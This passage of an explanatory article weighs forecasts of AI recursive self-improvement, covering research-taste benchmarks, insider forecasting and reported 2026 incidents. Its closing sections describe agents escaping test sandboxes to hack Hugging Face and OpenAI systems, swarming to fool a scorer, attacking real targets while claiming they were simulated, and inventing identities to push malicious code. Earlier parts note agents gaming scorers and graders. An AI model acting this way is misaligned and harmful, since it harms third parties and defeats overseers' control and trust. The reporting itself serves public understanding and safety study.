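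This is probably the best quantitative argument for a slower path, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the true figure has been rising. They also say it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published it in mid-September, before Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold speedups. Their figure also leaves out any improvement in AI's choice of experiments.

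A lab can speed up without a self-sustaining loop if it keeps getting more chips. More capable AI can bring in the money to buy them, and Cunningham and colleagues include that feedback in their fuller models. They note that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply of chips.

### When training takes months

Even perfect researchers would have to wait for their models to train. A lab that needs four months to train a large model and two more to test it and prepare it for use could build only two generations a year, one after the other, even if AI designed each one in an afternoon. That pace would allow little recursion within 3 to 12 months.

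Faster algorithms partly solve the problem of long training runs. A method that gets the same result from half the compute can train an equally good model in two months instead of four, or a bigger one in the same four months. Labs also keep improving a model after its largest training run, so they don't have to repeat that run for every gain.

Most experiments use smaller models, which helps if the results carry over to full-size ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand of them on the compute for a single full-size run. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, regards whether small-scale results carry over as a central question in the debate over a software-driven explosion. If the most important ideas can be shown to work only at large scale, automated researchers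 will spend much of their time waiting for large runs, however quickly they think.

Adding more automated researchers doesn't necessarily bring recursive self-improvement sooner, because some person or system has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In Patel's September podcast, Charlie O'Neill described a common assumption to the contrary, that once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, running hundreds of thousands of copies will outweigh any bottleneck. According to an analysis published by Epoch AI, methods of organizing research have usually improved fast enough to keep up, and Anthropic's teams of agents are a recent example. These methods may not keep up if automation increases the supply of research labor extremely quickly.

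### When nobody can grade the answer

A reader who used AI all day at work wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved doing the same. Patel partly agreed. He thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor. He argues that if AI becomes very good at AI research, that research will produce AI that is better at everything else.

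This depends on whether AI research is as easy to check as mathematics or as hard to check as video editing. Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a metric that AI can't game before training it to improve that metric. Wu thinks turning fuzzy goals into such metrics is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity. Methods that improve one measure often help elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation and later proved useful for generating images.

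Patel also answered the claim that progress depends on data that only experts in other fields can provide. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This answers the claim well for pretraining, but less well for later training for particular jobs, where it may take an experienced editor or manager to recognize good work.

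OpenAI's newest model is a reason to take Wu's worry seriously. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A lab that used such models as researchers could make a lot of measured progress and still need people to check whether it was the right progress.

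Cunningham and colleagues consider a related possibility, that AI progress speeds up in the "narrow" abilities needed to improve algorithms but brings little gain in the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. RSI would then arrive on time but have a weaker effect than expected. However, as Beren Millidge observed on Patel's podcast, training on checkable tasks already brings some wider gains.

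### TasteVal

For RSI, this dispute matters most when it concerns research taste, which researchers began to measure directly in 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most impressive result for AI. It tested 20 models on eight AI research problems that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote and kept secret.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split each job between two AI agents. The model they were testing read the problem, described an experiment and decided what to try next. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and computing limit, but no AI help in designing experiments. The best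 human attempt on each problem became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the human expert, so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human run cost $9,123.

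This is a strong reply to the argument about chips. A researcher who needs half as many hours of computing to reach the same result has, in effect, twice the experiment compute. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions from August. The chance that better taste alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, which is still more than a year after Harris's window closes. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

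They also added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If AI directs every experiment and the lab spends nothing on human researchers, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still account for a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put experiments at about 59% of the total. On this calculation, a lab with a similar budget would have to replace most of its researchers before progress could sustain itself.

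In TasteVal, the quality of the models' final answers, regardless of speed, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. This is compatible with the rapid gains in efficiency because improvements usually get harder as a run goes on, so a model can reach the expert's score in half the time and then finish only a little ahead.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most combined published methods or tuned existing ones. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people under the same conditions. But the experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The best of them measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check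 a result.

### Claude against 28 alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behavior in small open-weight models, such as deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, test them and share what they learned. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their methods' scores on several benchmarks, and the researchers hid another benchmark to check that the fixes were real.

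The best method improved on the untreated model in all ten cases, including on the hidden benchmark. Seven of the cases included a comparison with people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original behavior and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

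Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the top score from that many noisy tests makes that method look somewhat better than it is. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but the experimenters excluded those attempts.

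Two further results are more relevant to RSI. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised that model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The weaker model did a good part of one job in building a stronger one, but it could only write training data, and people chose the ten behaviors and the test.

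An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar outcome. Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, at a cost of about $18,000.

### TASTE and its rerun

The results were much worse when the models had to judge research before anyone had done it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

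That left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose it 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a November rerun described by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a coin flip would often score anywhere from 45 to 55%, so small differences between models mean little. The 77% figure also overstates how reliable human taste is, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. TASTE measures whether a model shares the considered opinions of a group of safety researchers, and those opinions may be wrong.

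### Why all three results can be true

| Study | The AI's job | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Design experiments on a given problem | A score after each submission | 2.3 times the best expert's compute efficiency |
| Chen and colleagues | Find a fix for a given bad behavior | A score after each method | Beat the best human idea in about 6 hours |
| TASTE | Choose the better of two proposals | None | 60%, against 77% for people |

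In TasteVal and the alignment experiments, people had already chosen the problem and a way to score the answers, so a model could try something, see whether it worked and try again. TASTE requires a judgment with no chance to test it. A researcher who is poor at guessing which idea will work can still find a good one by trying 150 of them.

Jaffe and Sherburn have some direct evidence that the models' performance depends on feedback. They hid the scoring method on four of their problems, so models had to guess what a good answer would look like and build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't see theirs. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

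Studies outside AI safety also found limits to models' research abilities, though not the same limits. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose research based on papers available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches, which is almost the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. The scoring may explain part of this, since *IdeaTaste* rewards models for predicting what scientists will do and would penalize a better approach that nobody tried.

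For RSI, much depends on how much compute a wrong guess wastes. When an experiment takes 30 minutes on one chip, a bad idea wastes almost none, and AI that tries everything will beat a person with better instincts. But a lab can't start 150 frontier training runs and keep the best one. It needs someone who can choose well in advance which runs to start, and until AI can do that, a sensible company would keep people in charge of those choices even if AI did all the other research. AI could get around this by testing each direction on small models first, but only if what works on small models also works on large ones.

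## How much weight insiders' forecasts deserve

Harris told Kantrowitz what other people believe, so the reliability of his answer depends on their judgment and on how accurately he reported it. Under the headline of Booth's article, *TIME* asked whether to believe the people building AI when they predict a violent acceleration. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and in August 2026 this difference in knowledge was unusually easy to see.

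### What Anthropic said in August, and what it knew

That month, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," which is the acceleration threshold in the company's policy. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic thought it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

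METR read a private version. In it, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

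The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective computing power grows 81-fold in a year at double the old speed, and would grow 76-fold at 1.97 times that speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and disputed only how sure the company could be that it was still under the threshold.

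Anthropic's public sentence was true of its central estimate, but unlike the private version, it would have led readers to think the company was safely below its threshold. Outsiders learned about the difference in November, almost three months later. An employee who spoke to Harris in October could therefore have known things that weren't yet public, which is the best reason to take such testimony seriously.

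Insiders' advantage is mostly in knowing what AI can do now. An engineer who uses a model three months before its release knows what publicly available AI will be able to do in three months. For the other nine months of a one-year forecast, the engineer has to extrapolate like everyone else.

### Outside forecasters guessed too low

Independent experts did not forecast 2026 better than insiders did, so that year's record gives no reason to prefer them as a guide. Greenblatt forecast that AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the odds of a 1.7-times speedup were under 4% in the AI Futures Project's boldest model. Both figures look much too low beside METR's estimate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

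Professional forecasters had made the same mistake in 2021, when the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned them to predict AI's progress on a benchmark of competition mathematics. They expected the best score to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was about 50%.

These misses are a reason to move towards the insiders' forecasts, but not necessarily all the way. The 2026 forecasts look bad only if METR's central estimate is roughly right. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and if AI caused four fifths of that, Greenblatt's range was correct. Outsiders also underestimated how much AI was helping people do research. Harris's contacts were predicting that people would leave the process, and someone can be wrong about that even if they are right about how much AI helps.

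### Who talks to Harris

Kantrowitz said Harris talks to the labs' safety staff more than almost anybody. Many people choose safety work because they think dangerous AI may come soon, and those who contact a well-known critic of the industry are probably more worried than their colleagues.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 100 of them expect RSI within a year. If half of those 100 talk to Harris about it, but only 5% of the other 900 do, he hears from 50 people who expect it and 45 who don't. He could then honestly report that most of the people he talks to expect RSI within a year, even though 90% of the lab's employees don't.

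Safety staff may also be better informed than most of their colleagues, because part of their job is testing what new models can do. Even if Harris's sample is unrepresentative, it could still include some of the right people to ask.

Insiders' forecasts can look very different after follow-up questions. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

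Almost a third of a group of insiders at first appeared to take seriously an important step towards RSI within three months, but most no longer did once someone asked what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR later pointed out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. If Harris's friends made similar remarks in casual conversation, it's quite possible that nobody asked them what they meant.

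METR also worried that Anthropic might have pushed employees towards safer answers by following up only with those whose answers implied high risk. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but the survey's wording also favoured safer answers. Employees could read in the title and opening that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR asked for an option such as "<1%".

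Anthropic also counted the missing answer as a "no" when it wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR listed this mistake as a significant issue in its original review. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it had to rely on outside evidence to reach that conclusion. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this criticism, but it neither did so nor made any redactions.

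### How well people judge their own speed

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, so an insider who feels ten times as productive as last year may be wrong to conclude that the end of human research is near. The classic evidence for this is METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers working on software they already knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%.

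So a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI, but felt to the developers like 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, as Dubach notes in a summary of METR's productivity work.

This is now a historical result. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Returning participants finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though both intervals included a slowdown. Some people shared the 18% figure as METR's new finding, but Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had called the data too compromised to support a conclusion. METR (2026) explained that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and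 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which probably made the speedup look smaller than it was.

Developers had also started running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that the newer models, unlike those from early 2025, were probably speeding developers up materially.

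People may still overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown among its developers. METR's own employees, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

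These figures can be used to roughly correct the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in October. Dividing 12 by the 1.5 from the 2025 trial gives 8. If value rises less than speed by as much as it did in the May survey, the result falls to between about 4 and 5. Neither study was about Anthropic's staff, and the errors might be larger for people who work with unreleased models all day. Still, a bias of the size researchers have measured would greatly reduce the reported gain but not come close to eliminating it.

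Measures of output also suggest that the gain is real. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the gain can't be explained by the best workers adopting AI first. The effect wasn't limited to code, since the company was also closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. At METR, Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. All of them implied that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

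In the employment study, Wilmers and colleagues also conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, a limit that someone who feels very fast might overlook. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Seeing that they slow the agents down could lead people to expect RSI soon. But it could also mean that they are already giving up some understanding of the work to go faster, which would not show that they are no longer needed.

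### The charge of hype

Some critics think all of this gives the companies too much credit. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse both present the technology as inevitable and immensely powerful, which helps companies sell it and draws attention away from harms such as surveillance, bad automated decisions and the treatment of workers. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, argued in *Tech Policy Press* in 2025 that policymakers were acting as if artificial general intelligence were imminent, although most researchers didn't think it was. On the podcast *Better Offline*, Ed Zitron and his guests regularly accuse journalists of repeating AI executives' predictions without asking for proof.

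The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. People who doubt that AI will transform the world are less likely to join an AI lab and more likely to leave. Those who stay spend their days with others who believe it will, and usually own shares that will be worth far more if they are right. They lose little when a predicted date passes, because they can name another one. Harris's assurance that insiders "seriously believe this" doesn't answer the argument, since sincere people at a lab could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic was also about to offer shares to the public when Harris spoke, so the prediction that AI would soon build itself had an obvious commercial use.

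This is a good reason to discount what insiders say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a company with a real breakthrough would have the same motive to talk about it. A better test is what the companies do when exaggeration would hurt them. In its August report, Anthropic chose the less impressive description of an almost exactly twofold acceleration, and in the survey of 16 employees, it counted a missing answer as a "no." Both choices are evidence against the idea that the company was trying to look as powerful as possible.

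Anthropic had a motive for those mistakes too. It acknowledged in its February report that it would need to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that Claude couldn't automate research, so modest claims about Claude meant less work. Its incentives vary by document. In its prospectus, it has reason both to promote its technology and to be careful, since investors like to hear about powerful technology but can sue over material falsehoods. Companies rarely get into legal trouble for warning about too many things that "may" happen. Stating that Anthropic had met its acceleration threshold was legally riskier, because it was a claim about a decision the company had already made.

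Salvaggio's point about expert opinion was fair in early 2025. In a survey that year by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But they were judging one route to AGI, not how soon AI could automate research, and they answered before most of the progress that changed forecasters' minds in 2026. AI has since solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain as marketing.

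Bender and Hanna's charge of distraction is about priorities, so it doesn't make RSI any less likely to arrive soon. Even if RSI were certain to arrive in June, they could reasonably complain that a worker fired by a faulty algorithm needs help today.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

A record of past predictions is more useful than guesses about motives. The table covers some of the best-known forecasts with dates, which aren't a random sample because people tend to remember bold predictions and forget cautious ones.

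| Who and when | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, August 2023 | In 2 to 3 years, AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Right |
| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within 2 years | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Too vague to score |
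| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Late |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can produce new insights, probably in 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A research "intern" by September 2026 | Right, in OpenAI's judgment |
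| Ryan Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Wrong (too low), if METR is right |
| AI Futures Project's boldest model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7 times speedup by November | Wrong (too low), if METR is right |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, March 2023 | 2023 is the year content-based verification breaks | Too vague to score |
| Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | 2024 will be the last human election | Wrong |

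Amodei's forecasts about code are the most useful comparison, because they came from the head of a lab, covered 3 to 12 months and concerned the automation of the lab's own work. He made them at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, and expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September of that year. In October he said that this had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But the figure Anthropic published for its whole codebase in June 2026 was only "more than 80%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Some teams may well have passed 90% by September 2025, but Amodei's date was too early for the company as a whole, and even more so for the world's programmers.

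Amodei's forecast was also much closer than many people expected in March 2025, when plenty of programmers thought it absurd that AI would soon write most of a leading company's code. He was right about the direction but underestimated how long the last part would take. What he expected within 6 months had not clearly happened after 15, so it took at least 2.5 times as long. If Harris's insiders are wrong by the same factor, their 12 months becomes 30, and the latest date moves from October 2027 to April 2029. One forecast is a poor basis for a general rule, and progress has sped up since. But forecasting RSI without people also means predicting how long the last part of a job will take, which is what Amodei got wrong.

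OpenAI's intern forecast and Altman's forecast about new insights did better. Both were about a capability appearing for the first time, which requires only one system that has it. A forecast that AI will do *all* of something is wrong if there is even one part AI still can't do.

### Harris's own record

Harris's dated predictions have done worse than the insiders'. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a March 2023 talk, Harris and Aza Raskin, another co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that 2024 would be the last human election. They explained that people would still run for office, but whoever had more computing power would win. Campaigns did use AI in 2024, but there is no good evidence that computing power decided the result. The talk's warning that verification "breaks" is harder to judge, because that could mean anything from a few frauds to the collapse of banking. Voice cloning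 has fooled families and some security checks.

His broader warning, that competition would push companies to release AI faster than they could make it safe, had no date, so it can't be scored in the same way. More than a thousand lab employees have since signed a letter describing a similar pressure. The billing for his 2025 interview featured "runaway" AI research by 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

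Harris was passing on other people's opinions in November, so how accurately he reports them matters more than his own predictions. *The A.I. Dilemma* opened with the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim came from a real 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and the median answer was 10%. But fewer than 200 people had answered that question, and it asked about the wider category of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Harris later overstated another real document when he described the employees' letter as 1,300 people who "want to slow down."

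Harris didn't invent a source in either case, so it's reasonable to believe that people at the labs told him something like "3 to 12 months." But he tends to drop qualifications. On Kantrowitz's show, he could have used the same words to report an insider who said "I wouldn't rule out next summer" and one who said "I expect it by next summer."

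## The "sci-fi behaviors": deception, swarms, hacking and shutdown resistance

Harris's remark about AI's behavior is easier to check than his report of what insiders believe, because the evidence is public. He named four behaviors: deception, swarms, rogue hacking and resistance to shutdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government have all published accounts of 2026 incidents involving at least one of the first three, and one incident at OpenAI involved all three. The evidence for shutdown resistance is older and weaker.

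### Hacking: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July.

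The trouble began two months earlier, in May, during training. OpenAI meant to keep most of its agents apart, but some started leaving notes for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. By the end of the month some had also reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed both, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't grasp their significance. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the system. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and OpenAI resumed testing.

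The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

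On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking others for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and they soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

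That search led them to Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found and shared login details that people had left exposed online. The agents broke in on 11 July, and roughly 700 eventually took part. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

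Other agents had targeted OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and that day a security alert finally led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

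The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the string was right and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, and OpenAI also describes the search for solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents aimed more to understand the scorer, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

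The agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI had told them to attack something, though, so the incident is less like science fiction in which a peaceful machine turns on its owners. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds. One stopped for that reason, then carried on after another agent gave it permission. A few refused to take part and left.

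### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three cases among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

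In all four cases, Anthropic gave Claude a practice hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Did so after trying and failing to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of customer or business data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
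| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and then entered a security company's systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realized that the target was real and stopped |

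In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The company tested the explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but not much less likely to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

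The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often they would attack a real target.

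### Swarms

The agents in the OpenAI incident used the word "swarm" themselves. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

They also organized themselves. One agent with an unusually large budget took over from the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Others specialized in searching for credentials, building shared tools or coordinating the break-in. Some persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, partly because some members sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the rest.

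The agents duplicated one another's work, ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. They also argued about tactics. For example, when one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to. The investigators used AI to sift the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

OpenAI thinks the habit came from training models to work together when given tools for doing so, which the models then generalized to situations where they were supposed to work alone. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common as training went on. OpenAI also found that agents didn't consistently question goals that came from other agents, so a bad idea could spread from one agent to the rest.

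A weaker example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its hacking exercises in July, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, however, copies of Claude worked alone.

### Deception

The same AISI exercise produced the clearest case of AI deceiving people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five.

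In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also messaged other people to persuade them to run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

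Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception emerged because the model kept looking for a way to finish a difficult task. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The main dispute is over what the model understood. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, and if they were, its lies deceived nobody. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this defense for AISI by recreating the exercise. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

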